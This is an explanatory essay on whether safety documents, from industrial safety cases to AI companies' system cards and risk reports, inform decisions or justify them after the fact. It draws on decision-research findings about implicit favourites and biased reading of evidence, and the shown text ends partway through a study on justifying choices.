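# Post-hoc justification of organisational decisions by safety documentation

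## What a safety document is meant to do in a decision

A safety document is any written assessment that an organisation offers in support of a decision to build, run or release a system. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written such documents for decades, and AI companies now publish their own. People usually expect the assessment to help the organisation decide whether to go ahead. Critics in several industries suspect that managers often decide on other grounds and somebody then writes the document to defend the decision, which is called post-hoc justification.

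An AI company might release a model and, at the same time, publish a safety report that rates its risk as low. An outsider cannot tell whether the company finished the report before or after it decided to release the model. A bad test result might have stopped the release or changed its terms if the report came first, but could only have made the report harder to write if the decision had already been made. The report could be identical in both cases. Whether the order matters then depends on what people take the report to be evidence of.

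### Safety cases

The oldest document of this family is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, the safety engineer Hawkins (2025) works through a small example for an insulin pump. Its top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and each term in that claim needs a definition. "The pump" means the device in one particular design document, "routine use" means use according to the user's guide, and "adequately safe" means that the makers have reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable.

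The argument is the reasoning that connects the claim to things one can check. Here it takes each hazard in turn. The makers' log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and the claim holds if they have dealt adequately with each and the log leaves nothing out. The argument rests on evidence, which for low blood sugar might be a bench test in which the pump cut off the dose at its limit every time.

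According to Hawkins, whoever writes down the top claim is setting out to learn whether it is true, not assuming that it is. The same claim can therefore head an inquiry into whether it is true or a defence of it, and the diagram underneath looks much the same in both cases.

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry of the 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction there to 1965. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 led more of British industry to adopt it. Offshore, the law came to set goals and let operators choose how to meet them. In return, an operator has to "set out and justify" how it manages its risks, in the words of the trade body's handbook, OGUK's *Guidance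 on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014). "Justify" is neutral here, because the system requires the operator to give its reasons in advance, to somebody who can still refuse. *Safety Cases* notes that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in Britain need a safety case before they can be approved. The operator's side therefore writes the case, and an outside authority decides whether to approve the system.

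### System cards and risk reports

At an AI company, the people who write the safety document and the people who make the decision usually work for the same firm. The most familiar such document is the system card, a report the company publishes on a model's safety test results and safeguards. Cards vary a good deal in length and emphasis. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counts about 31 pages in OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, with 16 on the gravest risks and seven on ordinary safety tests.

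A risk report is broader than a system card. It assesses the overall danger from an AI company's models, sometimes covering several at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first under its current policy in February 2026. Its system cards come out with each new model, while its risk reports are due every three to six months and cover the company's activities as a whole, including models that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) weighs what the models can do against the safeguards and security around them, and rates the risk of each kind of catastrophe. The ratings ranged from "very low" to "low", the latter with substantial uncertainty, and the company concluded that its development and deployment "to date" had been worth the risk to society. Part of that conclusion was therefore about things the company had already done.

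These reports have come to resemble safety cases in form. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, to structure its section on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful aims of its own.

Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see the full text of a risk report, other staff see a lightly redacted version, and the public sees a more heavily redacted one. Outside reviewers sometimes see the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Even so, most of what any reader knows about the risk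 comes from the company being assessed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also points out this limitation.

### The official sequence

In principle, an organisation assesses the risks, writes up the assessment, has it reviewed and then makes its decision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out this order for risk reports. Experts inside the company assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The report and their comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,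 are told of the decision afterwards. Their approval of the report is required only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

In that order an assessment can change the outcome, but the actual timetable doesn't always follow it. A risk report covers every model that is already public on a cut-off date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. The executives decided to release those models earlier, based on whatever testing they had at the time. The report can still affect whether the models stay available, under which safeguards, and what the company does next. Formal outside review also tends to come late. The company sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days, by which time the executives have normally given their approval.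 Anthropic says it will try to move this review ahead of the board's.

So one has to specify the decision. A decision point is the moment at which an organisation commits itself to a course that is hard to reverse, whether or not a formal meeting marks it. Public release is an obvious decision point, but the one that matters may come earlier. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Opus 4.6 before anyone outside the company could, as they do with its other leading models. If the worry is that a model might sabotage work inside the company, the exposure starts with that internal use. The August report has a section on the review that precedes this use. An organisation can also reach a decision point without any review, for instance when a sales team has promised customers a launch date and nobody is willing to retract the promise.

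### Informing and justifying

On the informing account, the document, or the work that went into it, could have changed the decision. More precisely, some possible finding would have led to a different choice. A crash test that a car passes still informs the decision to sell it if a failure would have kept the car off the market. So even when every report in a long series is favourable, each may have informed the decision it was written for.

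On the justifying account, the organisation made the decision on other grounds and had the document written to defend it. This can happen without anyone lying. The tests may be real and the numbers correct, but no result would have led the people in charge to decide differently.

Britain's safety regulator, HSE, published a list of mistakes that firms make when they assess risks, with 26 case studies, in *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment*. JOIFF, an organisation for industrial emergency crews, passed the list on in its *Incident Report*. The first pitfall is carrying out an assessment to try to justify a decision that somebody has already made, and the last is doing nothing with the results. The two can look alike from outside, but in the second case the assessment may have been done in good time and in good faith, and then ignored by managers. The list is evidence that inspectors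 encounter post-hoc justification, but it does not show how often.

One document can also fit both accounts, because a release involves several choices. Tests for help with biological weapons might determine which filters a company switches on, even if the company was always going to launch. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. Most of these address whether a finished model is safe to deploy. A case that starts at that point can inform the decision to deploy, and perhaps the choice of safeguards, but it comes too late to affect the choices made in training. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not because the planes passed flight tests.

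### Records, and work that comes before the text

Not every document written after a decision is a justification in this sense. Organisations should record what they decided and why, and they can legitimately publish an open record of a past decision. Anthropic's policy requires this in some cases. If the company has used certain powerful models internally between two risk reports, the next report must describe how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable given what it has learned since. The problem arises when an organisation presents such an account as an input to the decision and lets readers believe that it waited for the account before deciding.

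A record can also reflect badly on its writer. In its August report, published on the 14th and covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic gave itself a worse safety rating than it had in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report was a record of decisions up to mid-July, and it could also inform later ones. In the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic repeated the worse rating, a "low" risk of catastrophic harm instead of the earlier "very low", and referred readers to the August report for the reasons. The rating did not prevent the release of either model, though it may have affected the conditions.

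Safety engineers also distinguish the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which sets it out in writing. Most of the benefit may come from the work of building the case. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases help by pushing engineers to understand their own system better, which might not happen if software produced the argument. If an engineer discovers in March that a valve can stick and has it redesigned, the work has informed a decision even if the report is not ready until June.

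The dates on AI documents need the same care. In April 2026 Anthropic announced, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that it had decided to withhold the model from general release because of a large increase in its capabilities. The final text of the card must have been written after that decision, but someone must have measured the capabilities before it. The order is less clear for Google's Gemini 2.5 release in 2025. Google called the release a preview and planned to publish the detailed technical report only once the models were generally available, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google's staff may have finished every relevant test before the public could use the models, but readers at the time had no report that would show whether they had.

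The distinction between safety work and the report that documents it is fair to organisations, but also convenient for them. A company whose report came after the decision can always say it did the work beforehand, and outsiders seldom see that work. An early date also proves little on its own, since people can privately make a choice and write a defence of it well before they announce it.

### Why the difference matters

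A justification mainly harms people who mistake it for an assessment. Suppose a reader believes, before seeing any report, that a new model has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. An honest assessment would clear 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Out of 100 such models, the assessors would clear 76 safe ones and 4 unsafe ones, so a favourable report should raise the reader's confidence from 80 to 95 per cent.

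Suppose the company would have published a favourable verdict whatever its testers found. It would clear all 100 models, including the 20 unsafe ones, so the verdict should leave the reader's confidence that a model is safe at 80 per cent. A reader who cannot tell this procedure from one that depends on the test results will still go to 95 per cent. The extra 15 points of confidence are unfounded, and they may persuade a board member to stop asking questions or a customer to drop a precaution.

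The figures are invented and the second case is an extreme. Most real documents fall somewhere between the two, and a careful reader can still learn from the test results in a report whose verdict was decided in advance, as long as the writers did not include only the good ones. But the worry also applies to real documents. Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, found that its safety case was essentially a "paperwork" exercise that had missed the key dangers, as Hawkins recounts.

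In the example, 80 of the 100 models are safe. A company that released one of those 80 on instinct, and had the report written afterwards, would have been right to release it. A justification written after a decision therefore does not prove that the decision was bad. The managers may have had good reasons that they did not write down, or long experience with similar systems, or they may have been lucky.

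A document that does inform decisions may still not make a system safer than the alternatives would. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, found very little research on whether safety cases work, and none of the evidence was strong. They are more confident that producing one has some effect, if only because it costs money that would probably have gone to other safety work. Justifying a settled decision also diverts effort, because engineers who spend a month on it are not spending that month looking for faults such as sticking valves.

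## How a preferred option forms before the comparison

Managers can settle a decision early without knowing it. They may spend weeks gathering information and comparing options in good faith when a colleague could already guess which one they will choose. An implicit favourite is an option that a decision maker already prefers, often without admitting it, while still searching for and comparing alternatives. The idea comes from research on students looking for jobs, and it only partly fits a company.

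### Soelberg's job seekers

In the mid-1960s Peer Soelberg, a researcher at MIT's Sloan School of Management, complained that social scientists had built many theories of choice but had rarely watched anybody choose. In *Introduction to a Study of Decision Making* (1966), he proposed to observe in detail how fairly sophisticated people think through a hard decision, build a model of what they did, and then begin to test it on other and larger groups in real life. He studied how students finishing a master's degree chose their first job, and presented his findings in *Conclusions from a study of decision making* (1966).

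Soelberg wanted a decision that the person had rarely or never faced, had no ready rule for, cared about a great deal and could not work through exhaustively. The person also had to know that they were choosing and be free to choose. He doubted that anyone could reproduce such decisions in a laboratory.

Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt (1976), in *The Structure of "Unstructured" Decision Processes*, describe a model of how a student chooses a job. The student starts with a rough picture of an ideal job and looks for openings, partly by letting employers know that he is available. He judges each opening on its own as it appears. On most criteria, he asks only whether the job is good enough, but on one criterion, or at most three, he wants as much as he can get. He rejects jobs that fail and puts acceptable ones on a list for comparison. If he finds an outstanding job, he stops searching.

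At this point the decision maker has a favourite but does not announce it. He compares it with a second option, which Soelberg called the confirmation candidate. Ideally the favourite is better on every main criterion, so that he has nothing to trade off. If it isn't, he falls back on crude judgements such as "significantly better" and "a little better", which leave a good deal of room for interpretation. During this confirmation period he explains his choice to himself and works out which goals it serves. He announces a decision only after this and gives those goals as his reasons, so in effect he settles the criteria after the choice.

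It is hard to tell from outside whether someone chose the criterion or the option first. One student decides that training matters most and takes the job with the best training. Another is drawn to the same job because he liked the people who interviewed him, notices that its training is the best on offer, and concludes that training matters most to him. Both will tell their friends that they chose the job for its training, and both may believe it.

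### A launch decision

The same thing can happen with a scoring table. Suppose a company can launch a new AI model to everyone in May, or to 200 invited customers in May and everyone else in August. The product director has leaned towards the full launch since January. In February her team agrees on three criteria, weights them, and then scores both options out of ten. In April she revises the weights.

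| Criterion | Full launch | Staged launch | February weight | April weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year revenue | 9 | 5 | 30% | 50% |
| Protection against misuse | 4 | 9 | 50% | 30% |
| Ease of running | 6 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| **Total with February weights** | **5.9** | **7.0** | | |
| **Total with April weights** | **6.9** | **6.2** | | |

With the February weights, the full launch scores 0.3 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.9, more than a point below the staged launch. With the April weights, it comes out 0.7 ahead, although the individual scores haven't changed. If ease of running stays at 20 per cent, the full launch comes out ahead once revenue counts for more than about 42 per cent. The director can't learn from any test of the model whether revenue deserves 40 per cent or 45.

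She may have a good reason for the change. Perhaps a rival has just launched and the company now needs the money sooner. The change is a rationalisation if she would have looked for another argument had this one failed.

Soelberg's students did not calculate weighted averages, and the director does not need to either. She could turn protection against misuse into a requirement with a pass mark of 4, which both options meet. A pass mark of 5 would rule out the full launch. With the mark at 4, the staged launch's five-point lead on misuse no longer counts, and the full launch is better on both remaining criteria, by 9 to 5 on revenue and 6 to 5 on ease of running.

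Pass marks are normal in safety work and often sensible, since an insulin pump doesn't have to be the safest one possible. But it matters a lot whether the person who set the mark had already seen the scores.

The staged launch is the confirmation candidate, an option serious enough to make the comparison look real. A third possibility, holding the model back for six months to retrain it, was never included in the comparison. The final document will contain two options, three criteria and the April weights. Unless somebody kept the February version, a reader will have no reason to suspect that the result was ever different.

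### Criteria that move

Job seekers change their criteria during a search, and they are poor judges of how much. Wells and Iyengar (2005), in *Positive illusions of preference consistency*, surveyed 548 graduating students from 11 American colleges and universities as they began their job searches in autumn 2001, and again the following February and May. Each time, they asked the students for up to ten features of their ideal job. They then divided the number of features that appeared in both the first and last lists by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. The average was 0.26, about the score of two ten-item lists with four items in common.

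They also asked the students how strongly they agreed that their preferences had stayed the same. In May the average answer was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 9, a little above the middle. This figure is not directly comparable with the overlap of 0.26, because nobody knows what rating a student with that much overlap should give. But the correlation between the two measures was 0.07, so students whose lists had changed a lot felt about as consistent as students whose lists had barely changed. Those who believed they had been consistent also had fewer negative feelings during the search, were happier with the result and got more job offers, so they had little reason to give up the belief.

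Some of the movement is surely noise, since a student who forgets to write "salary" in May still cares about money. Nearly half of the original group had also dropped out by the last survey. The overlap figure does not show that the lists moved towards a job the student already preferred, which Soelberg's model requires.

People can have innocent reasons for settling their criteria late. Nutt (1986) found in *The Conduct of Decision Making* that executives who were unsure what was possible sometimes collected several competing proposals, studied them at length and drew their criteria from the proposals' features. Somebody buying their first hospital scanner, for example, may not know that noise matters until a supplier mentions it. Criteria formed this way come after the options but before the favourite, whereas in Soelberg's account they come after both.

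### Measuring a favourite nobody admits to

The model is harder to test than it looks. Almost twenty years after Soelberg's study, Power and Aldag (1985), in *Soelberg's Job Search and Choice Model*, still saw a need to clarify the model, some of its hypotheses and his measures. They read the model as a fixed sequence of four phases and found deficiencies in other researchers' later tests of it.

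If students choosing a job don't admit to a favourite, a researcher can't rely on their word for whether they have one. Asking them every two weeks which job they like best may prompt them to form a preference earlier than they would have, or to stick to one they have already stated. A researcher who tries to identify the favourite after a student has announced a decision will almost certainly pick the job the student took. The favourite therefore has to be recorded while the student still claims to be undecided.

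A prediction's success rate means little without a baseline. When a student has two offers, a random guess will be right half the time. Predicting that students will take the job they currently rate highest should do better than that, whether or not they rationalise. A high success rate would therefore show that preferences form early and last, but not that the later comparison was a sham.

### When the favourite is simply the best option

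A student who prefers a job offer in March and accepts it in May may have judged it correctly from the start. He could have spent the weeks in between really checking it and found nothing bad. If a bad enough discovery would have changed his mind, the comparison still informed the decision.

Field studies have trouble showing whether job seekers are biased towards an early favourite, as Soelberg proposed, or whether a good employer simply keeps making a good impression. For his dissertation, *Applicant Attitudes across the Recruitment Process* (2012), Swider surveyed 178 undergraduates eight times over five months as they looked for internships. Their opinions of the firm whose offer they eventually took rose faster than their opinions of the firms they turned down. Their views of the two groups of firms differed on image from the start, and on how well they would fit in after a little more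 than three weeks. Either explanation would produce this pattern.

Swider and Steed (2021), in *Applicant initial preferences*, combined a field study with a laboratory experiment. In the field, applicants' initial preferences among four firms predicted how their attraction to each firm developed over a five-month recruiting season, and which job they chose at the end. In the experiment, the researchers made one of two imaginary companies the applicant's initial favourite. This rules out the obvious alternative explanation, that the favourite started ahead because it was the better company.

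Applicants then interpreted the information about the two companies too favourably to the one they already preferred. This bias affected their choice when the companies were equally good or the favourite was moderately worse. When the favourite was severely worse, this effect was no longer statistically significant. That does not prove the bias had disappeared, but it is plausible that people keep a preference more easily after moderately bad news than after very bad news. If managers behave like these applicants, those who already favour a launch might still cancel it after a disastrous safety test but not after a mildly worrying one.

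DeKay (2015) reviewed experiments on the distortion of information and concluded that differences in how people would rate the evidence without distortion could not explain the effects.

None of these experiments shows that early favourites are usually bad. The favourite may well be the best option in most real decisions, since experienced people have some skill at spotting good ones. But the later comparison will tend to support the favourite even when it is not the best. In *Trying to choose which job you should take?* (Alsup, 2022), Swider says that knowing about the bias may reduce it slightly but does not eliminate it. He advises job seekers to look for information that counts against their favourite, and recruiters to become the favourite as early as possible.

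### One finished design

An early option has a further advantage because developing a second one costs the company money. Mintzberg and colleagues selected 25 decisions for close analysis from the reports of more than 50 teams of management students, each of which had spent three to six months studying an organisation and an important decision it had made. The 25 included an airline choosing a new jet, a radio station dismissing a star announcer, and a hospital introducing a new form of treatment after a political struggle.

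In 14 of the 25 cases the organisation designed a solution specially, such as a new building or product. In all 14 it developed only one option completely, though people sometimes chose between competing ideas at particular steps. Organisations that bought something ready-made usually picked from several candidates. Of the five that adapted an existing product, three worked out two full solutions. The researchers attributed the difference to cost, since a second finished design for a laboratory costs more than another supplier's brochure.

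Often only one option remained by the time of the formal evaluation. Mintzberg and colleagues write that when a solution was specially designed, the final evaluation frequently just ratified what the designers had already determined. Across all 25 decisions, they counted 83 occasions on which people evaluated and chose, and could separate the evaluation from the choice in only 18. They reviewed earlier field studies and found none in which decision makers had set weights for their goals before choosing.

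The method probably exaggerates the pattern. The student teams relied mostly on interviews conducted near the end of the decision process or after it, and Mintzberg and colleagues accept that people left out some false starts and failed steps. People could easily forget an alternative that was dropped after a month, but it is less likely that people in all 14 organisations forgot a second complete design.

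A company can also end up with a single finished design because its budget covered only one, even if nobody had an implicit favourite in Soelberg's sense. Either way, a safety assessor who comes in at the end has no safer design to recommend instead.

The people who approve the decision are often in a weak position too. In 14 of the 25 cases, somebody higher up or outside had to authorise the choice. They usually accepted or rejected the whole proposal, had little time, and knew less about it than its developers, who had a stake in the decision. In the few cases where acceptance was conditional, the developers tried to get round the objections without changing the essentials.

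### Solutions that arrive early

Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, studied how executives got from a need to a plan. For each decision, he asked two executives to describe what had happened, step by step, and met them again to resolve any differences. He kept 73 cases in which they agreed on the steps and could describe them in enough detail, which may have excluded some of the more bitterly contested decisions.

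In 83 per cent of the cases the organisation settled very quickly on the features of a concrete plan. Executives preferred this, and often demanded it, because they found uncertainty hard to tolerate. Many organisations copied another one, and in a fifth of all cases they copied a single prestigious organisation or unit almost exactly. Others went straight to one trusted contractor.

Some executives had a pet idea and waited for a problem that would justify it. Nutt describes how they read trends selectively to make the idea look like a response to an opportunity, or chose site visits and publications that made it look attractive. He also found that executives commissioned what he calls covert appraisals to obtain politically defensible arguments for an idea they already supported. Covert appraisals are about the closest parallel in this literature to a safety document written to defend a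 decision.

Still, that was not the normal case in Nutt's figures. Appraisals made up only about 7 per cent of the decisions, and some of those were overt, meaning the executive did not know whether the idea was any good and was open to changing it. In 62 per cent of all cases, people started from a problem and looked for a solution. Pet ideas and chance opportunities together accounted for 35 per cent. These numbers are compatible with the 83 per cent, because a hospital can have a real billing problem and still settle on the first billing system somebody shows it.

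Nutt later studied decisions in 317 organisations. In *Evaluating alternatives to make strategic choices* (1998), he found that in 14 per cent of cases the option's sponsor simply judged it to be right, and that these decisions rarely succeeded. Executives used analysis widely, and most kinds of it were quite successful. This is some evidence that a sponsor's favourite is not generally the best option. It is not decisive, because sponsors may rely on their own judgement most when a problem is too unclear to analyse, and decisions about unclear problems fail more often.

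### From one person to a company

Soelberg was cautious about applying his work to organisations. He thought one had to understand individual decision makers first, and he named several things a theory of organisations would have to add.

Organisations do several things at once, so they can act on one option while still comparing it with others. A student who is still comparing jobs has not usually rented a flat near one of them, but a company's marketing department can book advertising for May, and its engineers can rent extra servers, while the safety team is still running tests. Each step makes the full launch more expensive to abandon, even if no single person has decided to launch. Soelberg distinguished explicit choices, which he wanted to study, from cases in which people are already committed to a course of action. A company can be committed in this way while its executives still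 believe they are choosing.

He also expected people in organisations to respond to one another's wishes and to protect their careers and their power. An analyst who knows which launch the director wants may choose generous assumptions even if she has no preference herself. If she doesn't know, she may compare the options honestly, and the director may then change the weights. In such cases one has to ask who preferred what, who knew, and whether that person could determine the result, rather than whether "the company" had an implicit favourite.

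Involving many people in a decision can also protect it from one person's favourite, because others can block that option. A student choosing a job has no group that can block his choice. Mintzberg and colleagues counted 36 events that interrupted the decisions they studied, 16 of which were political deadlocks. Civic groups used the law to block an airport project, and a conservative advisory group repeatedly blocked the new treatment at the hospital. An unexpected new option turned up six times, and in four of those cases the organisation adopted it instead of what it had been considering.

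The person who writes a document may also be committed to its conclusion while the person who acts on it is still undecided. In more than 40 per cent of Nutt's cases, an executive handed development of a plan to an expert and withheld approval until the expert had demonstrated its value. The expert had to build a careful argument and sell it, so the report was advocacy, but the executive could still have been undecided when she read it. A safety case that engineers write to win approval can therefore inform the approver's decision, even if the engineers never doubted the conclusion.

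Soelberg also expected formal rules to limit people's discretion and make their decisions more structured than those of someone working alone. In the launch example, a rule that fixed the weights in February would have stopped the director from revising them in April, although she might still have been able to adjust the scores.

A company that makes the same decision repeatedly is more likely to have such rules. Soelberg deliberately chose a decision that each student would face perhaps once, and he expected people who face the same choice repeatedly to develop explicit rules for it and correct them as results came in. An AI company that releases several models a year can write down its criteria before the next model exists. It can learn quickly from its launches which features customers like, but it will learn much more slowly whether it accepts too much catastrophic risk, because a launch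 with a one in a hundred chance of disaster will usually go well.

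## How evidence is read in favour of the preferred option

A manager who leans towards one option can read every report on both and still misjudge what the reports show. In predecisional distortion, people who have not yet chosen read new evidence as more favourable to the option they currently prefer than a neutral reader would. Psychologists had long looked for this kind of bias mainly after a decision, and explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when new facts count against something they have done. On that theory, people who are still choosing should read the evidence fairly because they have not yet acted.

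Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, found that people distorted new information to favour the option they preferred. They did this both when the experiment gave them a preference in advance and when they began with none and developed one while deciding. Both effects were larger than the distortion that followed a choice.

### Measuring distortion

In a typical experiment, people choose between two unfamiliar restaurants and read about one feature at a time. After each feature, they rate how strongly it favours one restaurant or the other, usually from 1 to 9. They also name the restaurant that is ahead so far and say how confident they are. Researchers often describe the choice to them as a horse race, so that naming a leader feels less like making a decision.

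A control group rates the same features without having to choose. In stricter versions, each control reader sees only one feature, so they cannot carry over a preference from an earlier one. Distortion is the difference between a decision-maker's rating and the control group's average. It is positive if it favours the option that was ahead before the decision-maker saw the feature, and negative if it favours the other one.

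If, on average, people who lean towards the first restaurant rate an item higher than the control readers do, and people who lean towards the second rate it lower, their leaning is the most likely explanation. A positive score does not show that a particular person is biased, since she may know something the control readers don't.

Suppose an analyst at the AI company in the earlier example reads five reports on whether to launch a model to everyone or in stages. A rating of 1 strongly favours the staged launch, 9 strongly favours the full launch and 5 is neutral. Each control reader sees one report and has no decision to make.

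| Report, in order of arrival | Control average | Analyst's rating | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer survey | 6.0 | 6.0 | no leader yet |
| Tests of the misuse filters | 5.0 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
| Findings of outside testers | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |
| Trial of the monitoring system | 5.0 | 5.9 | +0.9 |
| Review of past incidents | 4.0 | 5.0 | +1.0 |

The survey favours the full launch, and the analyst then interprets each later report a little too much in that option's favour. Adding each rating's difference from 5 gives an overall score. The control averages give 1 + 0 − 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, which slightly favours the staged launch. The analyst's ratings give 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.6, which clearly favours the full launch. None of her ratings is more than a point from the control average, so a colleague who checked any one of them would probably find it defensible.

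The informing account requires that some possible finding could have changed the decision. The last report could still have changed hers, but only if it had been almost as bad as the scale allows. Before that report, the control total was +0.5, so any rating below 4.5 would have shifted it in favour of the staged launch. Her own total was already +2.6, so she would have had to rate the report below 2.4. If she still read it a point too kindly, control readers would have had to rate it below 1.4.

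These numbers are invented, but the analyst's average distortion of just under 0.8 is realistic. Professional salespeople choosing between two restaurants showed an average distortion of 1.37 on a nine-point scale. The effect on choices can also be large. According to DeKay, changing only the order of the items typically moves the share of people who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points.

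Asking people after every item which option is ahead might create the leaning researchers want to measure. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences* (2013) reports an experiment with 223 people in which leaving these questions out did not significantly change final choices. People also seem to form a leaning when they have nothing to decide. *Predecisional distortion of product information* (1998) found distortion in people who only had to read about two brands, and it was roughly double the distortion usually found after a choice.

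### Judging a single option

The people who approve a release often have only one proposal in front of them. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2007), in *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option*, tested whether people distort information even when there is no rival option. They asked 118 undergraduates to imagine that an aunt had given them $150 towards a handheld organiser, then described the device in six steps. Half read about its many functions first, which was favourable information, and about its $199 price fifth. The other half read about the price first and the functions fifth. The other four descriptions were neutral.

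Students who read about the device's good features first rated the neutral descriptions 6.06 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.86 for those who read the price first. In the end, 48 per cent of the first group would have bought the device, compared with 22 per cent of the second. The price, which was $49 over their budget, scored 4.06 when it came first and 5.02 when it came fifth, so students who started with the features no longer saw it as a drawback.

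Precise figures did not prevent the effect. Bond and colleagues offered 102 MBA students an imaginary lottery ticket with a 2.5 per cent chance of winning $200. Those who saw the prize first rated the chance of winning at 2.54 out of 9, compared with 1.96 among those who had not yet seen the prize. In a repeat without intermediate ratings, 51 other students said how many columns of figures they would add up to get a ticket. The average was 45.5 columns when they saw the prize first and 26.2 when they saw the odds first. A reader who is given a failure rate of 2.5 per cent in a safety report therefore still has to judge whether that rate is high.

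Another of their experiments is weaker evidence. Undergraduates assessed four scholarship candidates, and those who liked a candidate's first item also gave higher marks to the later ones. But nobody had manipulated the first impression, and a generous marker or a candidate who was good at everything would produce this pattern without any distortion.

Distortion may also make people surer than the evidence allows. In a more recent experiment, 142 MBA students played an executive deciding whether to run an advertisement which claimed, on poor evidence, that a cereal lowers cholesterol. They read four further paragraphs, which the researchers had tested on more than 500 people and rewritten until neutral readers found them balanced. Students tended to grow more confident in whichever choice their ratings moved towards. The correlation was modest (0.28) and does not show whether the distortion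 or the confidence came first, since confidence also leads people to distort evidence. Everyone also read the paragraphs in the same order, which may account for part of the trend.

The researchers asked 53 of the students how biased they thought they had been. The students' answers were almost unrelated to how much their confidence had shifted. An assessor's sincere statement that she kept an open mind is therefore very weak evidence that she did.

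### Arguments that fall into line

A safety case usually contains many separate arguments, and distortion can spread from one to the others. Simon, Pham and colleagues studied this with an invented libel case in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making* (2001). An investor named Smith had posted a damaging message about a software company, Quest, which then collapsed. The two sides disagreed on six points, including whether Smith had acted out of spite and whether the internet is more like a newspaper or a telephone system.

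Students first gave their views on these points as unrelated general questions, before they knew of the case. They then read the case, with instructions to hold off deciding because another judge was about to rule on a similar dispute, and rated the arguments again. Finally, they gave a verdict and rated the arguments a third time.

On a scale from −5 to 5, the average ratings of students who would later find for Quest and those who would later find for Smith differed by 0.80 at the start. The gap was 2.23 after they had read the case and 2.55 after the verdict, so about four fifths of the widening came before anyone had decided. Asking students to state a leaning before they rated the arguments made no difference. Their views on logically unrelated points also became correlated. For example, students who thought Smith spiteful became more likely to think that the internet resembles a newspaper,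 to which libel law applies. About half the students found for each side, yet 93 per cent were at least moderately confident in their verdict.

In two further experiments, the researchers asked some students to memorise the arguments, and others to prepare to explain them to somebody else, rather than judge the case. These students' views shifted about as much as those of students who expected to judge it. An engineer whose only task is to compile the evidence for a safety report may therefore take a side without noticing, even with no stake in the result.

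An assessor who is convinced that an insulin pump cannot deliver too much insulin may judge the evidence about infection more favourably as a result. The report will then seem to contain two independent reasons for confidence, although the second partly depends on the first. Anyone who counts the arguments in a safety document may therefore overestimate the support for its conclusion.

### Looking for evidence and reading it

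An assessor also decides which evidence to collect. Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, studied this choice separately from how people interpret the evidence. In their third experiment, 60 people considered buying a laptop and used a slider to show which way they were leaning. Before deciding, they picked five comments from sources they could expect to be favourable or hostile, and after deciding they picked three more.

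Before the decision, people who leaned towards buying took 38 per cent of their comments from favourable sources, and people who leaned against took 36 per cent. After the decision, buyers took 57 per cent from favourable sources and the others took 30 per cent. Yet both before and after deciding, people read the comments they had chosen as more favourable to their own side than they were. The participants rated one-sided searching as undesirable, and Chaxel and colleagues suggest that people avoid it because they can see themselves doing it, but don't notice when their reading is slanted.

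Other researchers have found one-sided searching before a final decision. Most of them asked people to state a preliminary decision or chose people who already held a view, and Chaxel and colleagues suspect that this produced more commitment than indicating a preference on a slider does. If they are right, a company's staff might search fairly while they only lean towards a launch, but start to search selectively once somebody records a provisional decision to launch in the minutes.

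Someone writing a safety document can therefore cite a balanced set of tests and still misjudge them. The misreadings in these experiments were small (about 4 points on a 100-point scale in the first two, and 6 before the choice in the third), but they can add up, as with the analyst's five reports.

### Having to justify a choice

Jonas, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2005), in *Giving Advice or Making Decisions in Someone Else's Place*, found that having to explain themselves can make people judge less carefully, the opposite of what organisations often hope. Some students briefly interviewed another student and then had to choose a present for that person, either a bottle of champagne or a lottery ticket. Others chose between the same presents for themselves. The students made a provisional choice and could then request further information from a list of 16 headings, half of which supported that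 choice.

Students who could only recommend a present requested 1.57 more supporting items than opposing ones. The difference was 3.00 for students choosing for themselves and 4.19 for those whose choice was binding on the other person. These last two groups looked at about the same amount of opposing information, so they differed mainly in how much supporting information they collected.

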